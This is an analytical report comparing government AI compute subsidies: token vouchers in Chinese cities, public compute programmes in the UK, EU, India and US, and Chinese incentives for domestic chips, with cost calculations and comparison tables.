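The Chengdu terms come from Yicai (第一财经), in *成都“词元券”新政公开征求意见 最高补贴50%、年度发放总额1亿元* (2026), which reports a total budget of 100 million yuan a year.

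### Reaching very small firms

Token vouchers can help companies that are too small to rent a cluster. In Guangzhou's Baiyun district, a company must spend more than 1 million yuan a year on compute to get a voucher worth 10% of the bill, according to the Baiyun District government's *Baiyun unveils new policy to support AI industry* (2026). A designer or programmer who works alone with a few AI agents will never spend that much on rented machines but still pays for tokens.

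Chinese officials call such businesses one-person companies, or OPCs, and several of the new policies name them. E-Town has served more than 500 and wants to attract over 5,000. Its instant platform suits them because their owners can't spare days for an application and have little cash to pay upfront.

Tokens are also easier to meter. A supplier has to count them to bill its customers, so a government can use the same record. Shanghai's audit form for tokens lists the supplier, the model, the number of tokens and the amount paid. For rented machines, the city also asks for the start and end time of every job. A token bill doesn't show whether machines sat idle, but the user pays only for the calls it makes, so it has no idle machines to account for.

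The entry rules of many schemes reduce this advantage. An earlier round of E-Town's model voucher required at least 100,000 yuan of API spending. The 2026 guide dropped that condition but still pays no subsidy of less than 10,000 yuan, so at a 50% rate an applicant must spend at least 20,000 yuan. Some districts, including one in Wuhan, set minimum revenue or staff numbers that exclude most small teams. A draft by Shantou's municipal government (汕头市政府) offers up to 40% towards AI toys, short dramas and "digital workers", but only for work on the city's own digital infrastructure. Huxiu points out that the cost of adapting software to a local platform can cancel out the discount.

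### The token as a unit

Tokens from small and leading models can differ greatly in production cost and usefulness, whereas a kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same whoever supplies it. Models also divide text differently, so the same document may produce different token counts.

Tokens from a single supplier aren't uniform either. Tencent Cloud's *Personal Token Plan Credit Deduction Rules* (2026) converts three kinds into a common unit, the credit:

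**credits = (cached input × a + new input × b + output × c) ÷ 1,000,000**

Cached input is text that the system has recently processed and stored. The letters stand for separate weights, so two requests with the same number of tokens can use up different amounts of a customer's plan.

Published valuations vary widely as a result. The University of Science and Technology of China gives each student and staff member 100 million free tokens a day, worth several dozen yuan, or at least $3, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Universities Hand Out Free Tokens as AI Becomes Campus Essential* (2026). That is about 3 cents per million tokens at the low end. One customer at a start-up park received 200,000 tokens with a cup of coffee. Huxiu values them at $0.50 to $1.50, or $2.50 to $7.50 per million.

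Most vouchers avoid the worst of this problem because they pay a share of the bill in yuan. If one model costs ten times as much per token as another, the subsidy per token is ten times as large. Users still have a reason to compare quality and price, though a weaker one than if they paid the full bill. The problem is more serious when a government or bank counts tokens instead. Huxiu warns that charging the same price for every token would encourage suppliers to cut costs by lowering quality. China has no national standard for measuring and pricing tokens across models, though officials and companies are discussing one.

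### A fixed voucher before and after a price cut

AI prices change much faster than subsidy rules. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year.

Suppose a company has a voucher worth 10,000 yuan that pays half its bill, and that 100 million tokens cost 40 yuan, in line with the value of the university's allowance. The number of tokens it can buy is:

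**tokens = (voucher ÷ subsidy rate) ÷ price per token**

The voucher supports a bill of 20,000 yuan, which buys 50 billion tokens. If the price halves to 20 yuan per 100 million tokens, the same bill buys 100 billion tokens at the same cost to the city. If the price instead falls 13-fold from its original level, the bill would buy 650 billion, again at no extra cost to the city.

The company may not need more tokens, however. If it still uses 50 billion after the price halves, its bill drops to 10,000 yuan and the subsidy it could claim drops to 5,000. Under E-Town's reimbursement rules it would receive nothing, because the minimum claim is 10,000 yuan. A minimum in yuan therefore excludes more users as prices fall, unless they buy more tokens or move to more expensive models.

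Ouyang and Huang (欧阳 and 黄, 2026), in *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略*, describe a cycle in which lower prices raise demand, and the higher volume spreads fixed costs and lowers prices again. Epoch AI's estimate applies to a fixed level of performance, and the prices companies face can rise for a time. Jamestown reports that a surge in agent use led to a compute shortage and higher cloud prices in China in early 2026.

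### When consumption earns a reward

Haizhu goes beyond sharing the bill by giving one-person companies up to 200,000 yuan based on their average daily token consumption. If the top award required a billion tokens a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, those tokens would cost 146,000 yuan a year at 40 yuan per 100 million. A company could then make a profit by generating text that nobody reads. If prices halved, the cost would fall to 73,000 yuan and the profit would more than double. A threshold set in tokens therefore needs constant revision to prevent such profits.

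Percentage subsidies also encourage waste, but the user pays part of the cost. With a 65% discount, a company pays 0.35 yuan for a task that uses 1 yuan of tokens, so the task is worth running even if its result is worth only 0.40 yuan. Ouyang and Huang find that the value users get from each token varies widely between applications, so total consumption is a poor guide to what a subsidy has achieved.

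False claims are a separate risk, and Huxiu warns of companies inflating their use to collect subsidies. Jiangsu deducts discounts, rebates and refunds before it calculates the payment. If a supplier invoices 100 yuan and quietly returns 50, a customer with a 50% voucher can claim only 25 yuan. Without the deduction, the customer could claim 50 yuan and get the tokens for free. The rule does not stop a company from paying full price for pointless calls.

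Banks have also begun to consider token consumption when lending. A start-up with no factory or other property to offer as security can take out a "token loan" based partly on its token use. In E-Town, six banks have extended nearly 2 billion yuan in credit to AI companies, considering their technology, staff and business prospects as well as their token use. In Haizhu, Bank of China sets loan amounts according to a company's contracts or actual token consumption, and had approved 28 million yuan in trial loans by the August launch. The district subsidises the interest on such loans by up to 2 million yuan per company a year. Chongqing is encouraging its banks to develop similar products.

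For the borrower, though, tokens are mainly a cost. Heavy use may mean that customers are buying its product or that its software is inefficient. Lou Feipeng, a researcher at the Postal Savings Bank of China, told Sixth Tone that exaggerated token data and overestimates of borrowers' ability to repay must be dealt with before the loans spread. Bank of China's version has some protection against these risks because the bank can also take money owed by the borrower's customers as security.

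## Public supercomputers and discounted cloud access outside China

China's city vouchers usually refund part of a bill from a supplier the user chose. Governments elsewhere more often supply the compute themselves or arrange it with private companies, and they select projects before the work begins. The United Kingdom and the European Union own supercomputers and give away time on them. India negotiates prices with private data-centre companies and pays part of each user's bill. The United States matches researchers with capacity contributed by federal agencies and technology companies.

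These programmes mostly measure awards in GPU-hours. Ten GPUs running for 100 hours use 1,000 GPU-hours.

### The UK AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives UK researchers, smaller companies and public bodies free time on supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine, has 5,400 Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an Nvidia GPU with a conventional processor (Hazell 2026, *UK Sovereign AI*). Cambridge has Dawn and its upgrade, Zenith, which opened in June 2026 with AMD hardware and about six times Dawn's performance.

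Applicants choose a route based on the size of their project. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes, and the government has run two more for companies.

| Route | Eligible users | Largest award | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK firms | 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months |
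| AI Open Access | UK researchers and developers working in priority fields | 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups the government considers strategically important | 1 million GPU-hours | – |
| Cloud pilot | Small and medium-sized UK firms | £400,000 of cloud credits | – |

The Open Access round of 2026 offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year if every chip ran continuously. *AI open access call* (2026), the official guidance, invited projects in fields such as fusion energy, materials science and medical research. The 8 million hours would cover five projects at 1.4 million hours each, or 160 at the minimum award of 50,000 hours.

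Applicants review one another's proposals. Each applicant receives up to five from a separate pool, so its scores cannot affect its own ranking. Any applicant that misses the review deadline is disqualified. Reviewers consider how ambitious and credible the project is, whether it needs a larger machine, and how the team will handle ethical risks. The organisers then sort the proposals into three tiers and allocate computing time to the top tier first. They can use a partial lottery to choose between proposals in the top two tiers. For an earlier round, which closed in December 2025, *AIRR compute opportunity* specified a panel of independent experts instead.

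Applications closed on 17 July 2026, and the first projects could start on 24 August. The government can pause a project if it needs the machine for something urgent.

Academics and companies both get the compute free, but for companies, UK subsidy law limits how much of a project's total cost the compute can cover. For a small firm the limit is 70% in industrial research and 45% in experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. A small firm that receives £100,000 worth of compute must therefore spend at least £43,000 of its own money on staff, software and other costs for industrial research, or £122,000 for experimental development.

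#### Adding rented machines

The government wants AIRR to have 20 times its current capacity by 2030, and plans to rent some of that capacity. *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small and medium-sized firms credits to spend with approved cloud companies. Firms had one week in July to apply, with a ballot planned if there were too many good applications. The credits resemble a Chinese compute voucher, but they can cover the whole bill, and firms must win them in a competition.

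DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026), a notice from the UK's science and technology department, describes a much larger planned purchase, worth an estimated £250 million including tax, under a contract due to run from June 2026 to March 2029. A single broker would buy computing time from several cloud companies and connect it to AIRR's existing application portal.

The government will also build a £750 million supercomputer that combines different kinds of chip. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) allots £350 million to established hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure. The other £400 million is for more specialised equipment, including new inference chips that the government will commit to buy in advance. The first part should open in early 2028 and the rest in the 2029–30 financial year.

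### The EU's AI Factories

The European Union shares its supercomputers between countries through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reports that researchers, public bodies and companies can apply for free computing time, although companies must publish their results.

In late 2024 the EU launched AI Factories, supercomputing centres that also support local AI firms. It originally planned 15 factories by 2026, with nine new supercomputers that would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. By October 2025 it had selected 19 factories. Companies new to supercomputing can ask for up to 5,000 GPU-hours and more experienced ones for up to 50,000, while larger projects go through peer review. Nagar and Eaves doubt that these efforts will come anywhere near closing Europe's gap with the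 United States. They also question whether public compute should go to start-ups and industry at all, or only to people who produce public goods such as scientific knowledge.

### IndiaAI: negotiated prices and a 40% subsidy

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion). Nearly half of it is for compute, mostly on machines the government doesn't own. Data-centre companies bid for the right to supply each type of chip, and the lowest bid sets the price.

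By March 2026 suppliers had offered 38,231 GPUs, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The first round brought in 18,693, more than two-thirds of them Nvidia H100s. According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), the 14 successful bidders include parts of the Reliance and Tata groups, and some bidders supply chips from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google.

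A start-up begins by logging in to the IndiaAI portal with a government digital identity and uploading its documents. IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?* requires start-ups to have official recognition, experience in AI, and either 5 million rupees (about $55,000) of annual revenue or 10 million rupees (about $110,000) of funding. A researcher needs an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers with at least five citations each, or a comparable publication record. Students, small businesses and government bodies have separate criteria.

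The start-up then submits a project proposal with a draft bill and a request for the subsidy. The portal automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, and a committee considers larger ones. The committee accepts requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next, so applicants wait about two to six weeks. A successful applicant has 30 days to start work and pays its share directly to the supplier.

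In a 2025 reply to the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house of parliament, the government said the average winning bid was 115 rupees per GPU-hour and promised to pay 40% of an eligible user's compute costs. It can pay the whole cost for companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products rely on, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

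Competitive bidding has produced some odd prices. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* lists a machine with eight H100s at 1,224 rupees an hour in March 2026, or 153 rupees per GPU. An eight-GPU machine with the newer H200 cost less, at 1,125 rupees, while one with a slower version of the H100 cost 2,008. Users can save more by comparing prices than they do from the 40% subsidy.

ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August the mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, an average of about 39,000 each. Of the 190 projects approved by March, government bodies had the most, with 78, while start-ups and small businesses had 46 and early-stage start-ups had another 30.

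#### From paying bills to buying time

Under the original design, suppliers earned money only when people rented their machines, and too few did. In October 2026 officials told Business Standard that they had changed the terms of the latest bidding round, which covers 10,000 new GPUs. The government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply. It is also likely to encourage suppliers to sell capacity abroad at commercial rates until Indian demand grows.

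The change moves much of the risk from suppliers to taxpayers. Ten thousand GPUs running continuously for five years provide 438 million GPU-hours. If the government bought all those hours at the earlier average bid of 115 rupees per GPU-hour, it would spend about 50 billion rupees, roughly half the mission's budget.

### The US National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire after two years but is becoming permanent, according to GovExec (2026). NAIRR mainly brokers access to resources that others provide. Federal agencies contribute time on their existing supercomputers, companies donate cloud credits and other services, and researchers apply for what suits their work.

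Very little of the compute appears in NAIRR's own budget. NSF has chosen the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a new operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* puts the centre's funding at up to $35 million over up to five years. That money pays for management and coordination and cannot be spent on machines.

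The NAIRR Pilot is free to users and offers an unusually wide range of services. UCR Research Computing's *KB008* (2026), a university guide, lists Nvidia GPUs, less common accelerators from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq, and credits for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers who aren't ready for a large project can first apply for a start-up allocation to test code and measure how much compute the full project will need. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme as open to US researchers and educators, and Nagar and Eaves add non-profits and some small businesses.

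A project or university course must have an AI component to qualify. Some companies also offer "deep partnerships", in which they work with selected research teams. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) explains that project areas, deadlines and expectations differ between partnerships.

Awards vary with the resource, and a single donor can make a large difference. Voltage Park, a cloud company, pledged one million H100-hours, according to NSF. *The NAIRR Pilot*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave an early estimate of about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours for the whole pilot (a node is a server that may hold several GPUs). CSET calculated that this was probably enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. Nagar and Eaves estimated that NAIRR's capacity in 2025 was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. That is close to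 the number of GPUs in Isambard-AI, but NAIRR serves a much larger research community.

| | UK AI Research Resource | IndiaAI compute | US NAIRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £750 million for a new supercomputer; about £250 million planned for cloud | Nearly half of 103.7 billion rupees | Up to $35 million for operations; partners contribute the compute |
| Chips | 5,400 Grace Hopper chips in Bristol; more machines in Cambridge | 38,231 GPUs on offer in March 2026 | Equivalent of about 5,000 H100s in 2025 |
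| Main users | Researchers, smaller firms, public bodies | Start-ups, researchers, students, government bodies | Researchers and educators |
| Selection | Peer review, expert scoring or ballot, depending on the route | Automatic below 5,000 GPU-hours, then a committee | Application for a particular resource |
| Price to user | Free | 60% of the bid price; free for some model builders | Free |
| Size of award | 10,000 GPU-hours or less to 1.4 million | About 39,000 GPU-hours on average | Varies by resource |

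### Canada, South Korea and Japan

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund is closer to a Chinese voucher. It has up to C$300 million to help small and medium-sized companies rent compute from a supplier they choose. It pays up to two-thirds of the cost of a Canadian cloud service, but only half for a foreign one.

In 2025 South Korea's government set aside about 1.46 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) to buy some 13,000 GPUs and chose three private companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, to install and operate them. The state gets most of the computing time for universities, start-ups and national projects without building its own data centre.

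Japan has paid up to half the cost of new AI machines at domestic cloud companies such as Sakura Internet, and a separate programme, GENIAC, helps selected model developers pay for compute.

### The cost of 10,000 GPU-hours

A project that needs 10,000 GPU-hours would occupy eight GPUs for about seven weeks. For an IndiaAI user renting H100s, the calculation is:

**user's cost = hours × bid price × (1 − subsidy rate) = 10,000 × 153 × 0.6 = 918,000 rupees**

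That is roughly $10,000 at about 90 rupees to the dollar. The subsidized price of 92 rupees an hour matches the figure a minister gave parliament in July 2025, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*.

| Source of compute | Price per GPU-hour | User's cost for 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway route | Free | 0 |
| IndiaAI, with 40% subsidy | 92 rupees (about $1) | About $10,000 |
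| IndiaAI bid price, without subsidy | 153 rupees (about $1.70) | About $17,000 |
| Unsubsidised cloud | $2.50 to $3 | $25,000 to $30,000 |

The unsubsidised rate is the least certain figure. It comes from an Indian minister's comparison with global prices in early 2025, reported in Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*, and cloud prices have changed since then. Each 50-cent difference in the hourly rate changes the bill by $5,000.

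If the minister's range is about right, India's negotiated price saves the user $8,000 to $13,000, and the subsidy saves about $7,000 more. Bidding therefore lowers the bill by more than the subsidy does. Suppliers may not be able to offer such low prices for long, which helps explain why they wanted permission to sell abroad.

The UK allocation is free but less flexible. UKRI, the agency that runs the Gateway route, gives users three months to use their GPU hours, so using all 10,000 would take about five GPUs running continuously. The route is meant for first-time users and for testing software before a larger application. A company running a product every day would still need a commercial supplier.

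### How the designs compare

Small requests are processed fastest in India, where the portal approves them automatically. Requests for larger projects take weeks in both India and the UK, while a company can often rent a few GPUs from a commercial cloud the same day. The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) argues that subsidised compute removes a financial barrier but adds an administrative one, because a government with limited capacity has to check who gets it. It favours vouchers that users can spend on any cloud with open technical standards, provided they publish the models and datasets they produce.

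Renting computing power also lets a government expand a programme more quickly. The UK planned for its cloud pilot users to start work within weeks of applying, whereas the full £750 million supercomputer will take at least three years.

NAIRR probably has the most varied hardware, although the choice depends on what its partners contribute. India offers Nvidia chips ranging from the small L4 to the powerful B200, as well as AMD and Intel chips. But the head of a research body at the Indian Institute of Science complains in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) that many of India's GPUs suit inference better than training the most advanced models. A consultant in the same article says leases last only seven days, which is a problem for a company in the middle of improving a model. UK users have to work with the chips in the machine they are given, and those using the AMD hardware in Cambridge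 may need to adapt software written for Nvidia GPUs before it runs well.

Ownership gives a government the most control. The UK can set quotas, favour particular fields and interrupt one project to make room for another. India decides who receives a subsidy, but private companies hold the machines and have their own customers to serve. The NSF depends on donors, who may favour research that uses their own products and can give less when demand from paying customers is strong.

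Hazell argues for national ownership by citing an incident from June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its two most powerful models from every customer after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them. British firms that had started building on one of the models lost access overnight. A publicly owned supercomputer only partly protects users from such interruptions. Isambard-AI and Zenith both run on chips from American companies, so the UK would still need US permission to replace or expand them if the US tightened its export rules.

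A government that buys machines also bears the loss when they become outdated. Epoch AI found that chips are typically used in frontier training for 3.9 years, and many public supercomputers run for longer than that. Older chips are still useful for research, so the loss is smaller for a university than for a company trying to train the best model. Building the UK's new machine in stages should help, because the government can choose some of the chips later.

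Renting chips on short contracts leaves the supplier with the risk that they become outdated. India loses much of that advantage by promising to buy five years of GPU time. If prices fall, the government will have paid the old rate for chips that users no longer want. NAIRR avoids most of the risk because it buys no machines, though its partners may donate capacity that is already outdated.

### National budgets and one company's spending

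All of these programmes are small compared with what a leading AI company spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, and OpenAI's spending has grown since. The figures below for the public programmes are rough annual averages.

| Buyer | What the figure covers | Approximate spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | Compute for research, training and inference | $7 billion |
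| European Union | EuroHPC's whole budget, 2021–27 | Over $1 billion |
| United Kingdom | New AIRR supercomputer and planned cloud contract, over about four years | $330 million |
| India | Compute share of the IndiaAI Mission | A little over $100 million |
| United States | NAIRR operations centre, without the donated compute | $7 million |

The four public figures add up to less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent in 2024. The total includes EuroHPC funding for weather models, physics and other work unrelated to AI, but it leaves out national machines such as those the US Department of Energy runs for its own programmes.

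The public total is also split among thousands of users. The UK's largest Open Access award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would cost about $4 million at $3 an hour. That is a lot for a university group, but OpenAI's 2024 budget would have covered it more than 1,600 times. Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, told Singh that India should concentrate its GPUs on a few strong teams, because scale matters so much for frontier models. That would leave less for the researchers and small firms that most of these programmes were set up to help.

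## Support that depends on using Chinese chips

Shanghai's compute voucher appears to cover rented accelerators from any maker, but other Chinese subsidies depend on where the chip comes from. Local governments have reportedly offered cheaper electricity to data centres that run Chinese accelerators, and Beijing has promised to help companies buy them. Officials have also reportedly barred foreign chips from some projects that receive public money. These measures create customers for Huawei, Cambricon and smaller Chinese designers, whereas research funding helps them develop the chips.

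### Half-price electricity

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some of China's largest data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* says the discount was only for sites with Chinese chips, which excluded operators using Nvidia or AMD hardware. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, names ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the beneficiaries.

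Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips that September, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025), and the Chinese replacements used more power. TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption* puts the increase at 30% to 50% over the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. Several companies complained to regulators about the extra cost, and the larger discounts followed.

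The subsidised price was about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Fudzilla's *China provides cheap juice for AI datacentres* (2025), a second-hand account of the same report. Some local governments also offered cash, sometimes enough to cover a data centre's running costs for a year.

A discount on this scale is worth far more than most vouchers. If the price falls from 0.8 to 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year saves about 350 million yuan. According to Lian (2026), Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, budgets 50 million yuan a year for compute vouchers and 128 million for its whole programme of support for AI and green computing.

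The provinces can offer generous support partly because they have surplus electricity. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, as Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*. Much of the new solar and wind capacity is in the west, where grid operators sometimes have to turn it off because there isn't enough local demand. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds that the largest data-centre clusters are in regions with the highest rates of wasted solar and wind power. China's energy plan for 2026 to 2030, published in June, treats computing as a source of electricity demand and calls for direct connections between data centres and clean power.

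Cheap power also suits Huawei's approach. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links many chips to make up for the weaker performance of each one, so it uses more electricity than Nvidia's equivalent. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) argues that abundant energy frees Huawei from power limits that Nvidia must design around.

The discount is poorly documented. The Financial Times relied on people familiar with the matter, and the provinces do not appear to have published any terms. It is unclear how much of a site's hardware must be Chinese, how long the discount lasts, or whether the provinces were still offering it in late 2026. Gansu has kept expanding its data centres, however. The provincial government expected its Qingyang cluster to exceed 150,000 petaflops during 2026, according to *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (Hu and Ma, 2026).

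### Help with buying chips

In April 2024 Beijing's municipal economy and information technology bureau announced that companies buying domestically controlled GPUs for AI computing services would receive "support based on a certain percentage of their investment". Reuters' *Beijing city to subsidise domestic AI chips, targets self-reliance by 2027* (2024) quotes the policy document, which gave no percentage. South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips* reports that the bureau also didn't explain how it would measure the investment.

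Under the plan, the city aims to be able to build AI computing centres entirely from technology under Chinese control by 2027. This is a little narrower than the complete self-reliance described in news reports, because it doesn't require the city to replace every foreign chip already in use.

An operator that receives a purchase subsidy doesn't have to trust that a province will keep discounting its electricity for years.

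The Beijing plan was still in force in 2026. Under the city's voucher terms for that year, rented machines must meet the plan's requirements for AI compute. That could favour suppliers with Chinese chips, though the terms do not list acceptable models. A follow-up plan from November 2024, *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案*, supports converting old data centres into AI computing centres. The city has not published its total spending on domestic GPUs.

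Extra voucher money for domestic hardware is harder to find. E-Town's guide for the first half of 2026 sets the same maximum rate for all GPU rental. Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, rewards domestic technology through a separate award. Under *渝中区促进算力经济高质量发展若干政策（试行）* (2025), a compute project based on Chinese technology can receive up to 200,000 yuan if it wins a national honour or takes on a national pilot, but a company can't qualify just by renting Chinese chips.

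Other cities set targets for data centres instead. Tianjin's 2024 plan, which Laoyaoba reprinted, called for more than 60% of the chips in the city's computing centres to be Chinese by 2026. Officials can pursue such a target through planning approvals and public contracts without changing the voucher rate.

### Foreign chips in state-funded data centres

The strictest measure is a reported ban on foreign AI chips. In November 2025 two unnamed sources told Reuters that the government had instructed new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The sources didn't identify the regulators responsible and didn't know whether the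 order covered the whole country.

Such a ban could reach most of the industry. Reuters reviewed government tenders and counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021. It also found that most Chinese data centres had received some public help with construction. In a northwestern province, one private company had already suspended a project that would have used Nvidia chips. A ban would also affect private AI developers. Ma suggests that China's large technology companies rely on state-backed data centres as much as on their own, which may help explain why they spend much less on infrastructure than their American rivals.

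By mid-2026 the central government was considering a broader requirement. Its main planning agency was drafting a programme to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres, with at least 80% of the core technology from Chinese suppliers. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) relays these details from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Unlike the 2025 order, the 80% requirement would leave some room for foreign parts. The programme's average annual spending would be more than 600 times Shanghai's compute-voucher budget.

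Some publicly backed projects still use or plan to use Nvidia hardware. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that Reuters found projects worth over 23 billion yuan built around restricted Nvidia chips, including ventures backed by local governments. The total covers buildings and power systems as well as chips, and some of the projects exist only as plans.

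One of the sites is in Gansu, a province that reportedly gives discounts for avoiding foreign chips. Its developers expected to install thousands of Nvidia processors before the end of 2026, though it is unclear whether any arrived. Some projects may have begun before the 2025 order or received an exemption. Local officials may also have ignored the order.

Figures for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market are also hard to reconcile. Nvidia's then chief executive said in 2025 that the company's share had fallen from 95% to zero, but the research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still supplied 34% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. The chief executive was describing Nvidia's ability to sell directly, and chips can reach Chinese buyers in other ways.

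| Measure | Confirmed in official documents | Reported from unnamed sources | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity discount for Chinese chips | National plan to connect data centres to clean power | Up to half the bill in three provinces | No public update |
| Subsidy for buying domestic GPUs | Beijing's promise to pay a share of the investment | – | Plan in force; rate and spending undisclosed |
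| Voucher bonus for domestic chips | Separate project award in Yuzhong | – | No higher rate in E-Town's terms |
| Limits on foreign chips | Tianjin's target of more than 60% Chinese chips | Ban in new state-funded projects; draft 80% requirement | Some Nvidia-based projects still under way |

### The cost of a unit of work

An operator choosing between chips needs to compare the cost of the same amount of computing. A simple version is:

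**cost per unit of work = (chip cost per hour + power × electricity price) ÷ output per hour**

The chip cost per hour is the purchase price divided by the hours the chip will run. Power is in kilowatts and the electricity price is in yuan per kilowatt-hour. Output could be the number of tokens a model produces or training steps it completes.

Suppose a Chinese chip needs 1.4 times as much energy as an Nvidia chip for the same work, the middle of the reported range. At the same electricity price, its energy bill is 40% higher. If the government halves the price for the Chinese chip only, the bill becomes:

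**1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 times the Nvidia bill**

The discount more than offsets the cost of the extra energy. A 29% cut would have made the two electricity bills equal. At half price, the Chinese chip's bill is 0.65 to 0.75 times Nvidia's across the reported range of 30% to 50% more energy.

Electricity is only part of the cost. By October 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards at a total list price of over $35 billion, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026). That is roughly $11,700 (80,000 yuan) per card, or 2.28 yuan an hour over four years of continuous use.

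The other figures are assumptions. The card and its cooling draw one kilowatt, which is probably generous, and electricity costs 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour before the discount. Electricity then makes up about a quarter of the total. Too little pricing for comparable Chinese chips is public, so the table includes one case where the hardware costs the same for a given amount of work and another where it costs 20% more. The last row also includes an assumed 10% loss of chip output from weaker software.

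| Case | Hardware (yuan per hour) | Electricity (yuan per hour) | Output | Cost per unit (yuan) | Difference from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, full electricity price | 2.28 | 0.80 | 1 | 3.08 | – |
| Chinese chip, same hardware cost, no discount | 2.28 | 1.12 | 1 | 3.40 | +10% |
| Chinese chip, same hardware cost, half-price electricity | 2.28 | 0.56 | 1 | 2.84 | −8% |
| Chinese chip, hardware 20% dearer, half-price electricity | 2.74 | 0.56 | 1 | 3.30 | +7% |
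| As above, with 10% less output | 2.74 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 3.67 | +19% |

With the discount, the Chinese chip's energy bill is 0.24 yuan an hour lower than Nvidia's. That saving is enough to offset hardware costs up to about 10% higher than Nvidia's. In the last case, even free electricity would only bring the Chinese chip's cost down to Nvidia's, 3.04 yuan per unit.

The discount matters less when chips are more expensive. If the Nvidia chip costs $34,000, as its leading model did in 2022, the same saving covers a price difference of less than 4%. Servers, networking and buildings reduce the discount's importance further by adding to the fixed cost. So does idle time, because an unused chip keeps losing value but needs little power.

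The calculation assumes that the operator can choose between Nvidia and Chinese chips. Nvidia told customers that it couldn't guarantee it would fill the October order, and its most powerful chips are barred from China. If a company can't get Nvidia hardware, the discount affects how much Chinese compute it can afford rather than which brand it buys.

### Learning and security of supply

Chinese chips have had trouble attracting customers even where their specifications rival Nvidia's, because developers are used to Nvidia's reliable software. Software improves when many people use it, report faults and write code for it, but few developers will do that for a chip with a small market. A subsidy can help by paying early users to adopt the chip before its software has improved. Manufacturers also learn from running thousands of chips together, since many problems with networking, cooling and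 failed parts appear only at that scale.

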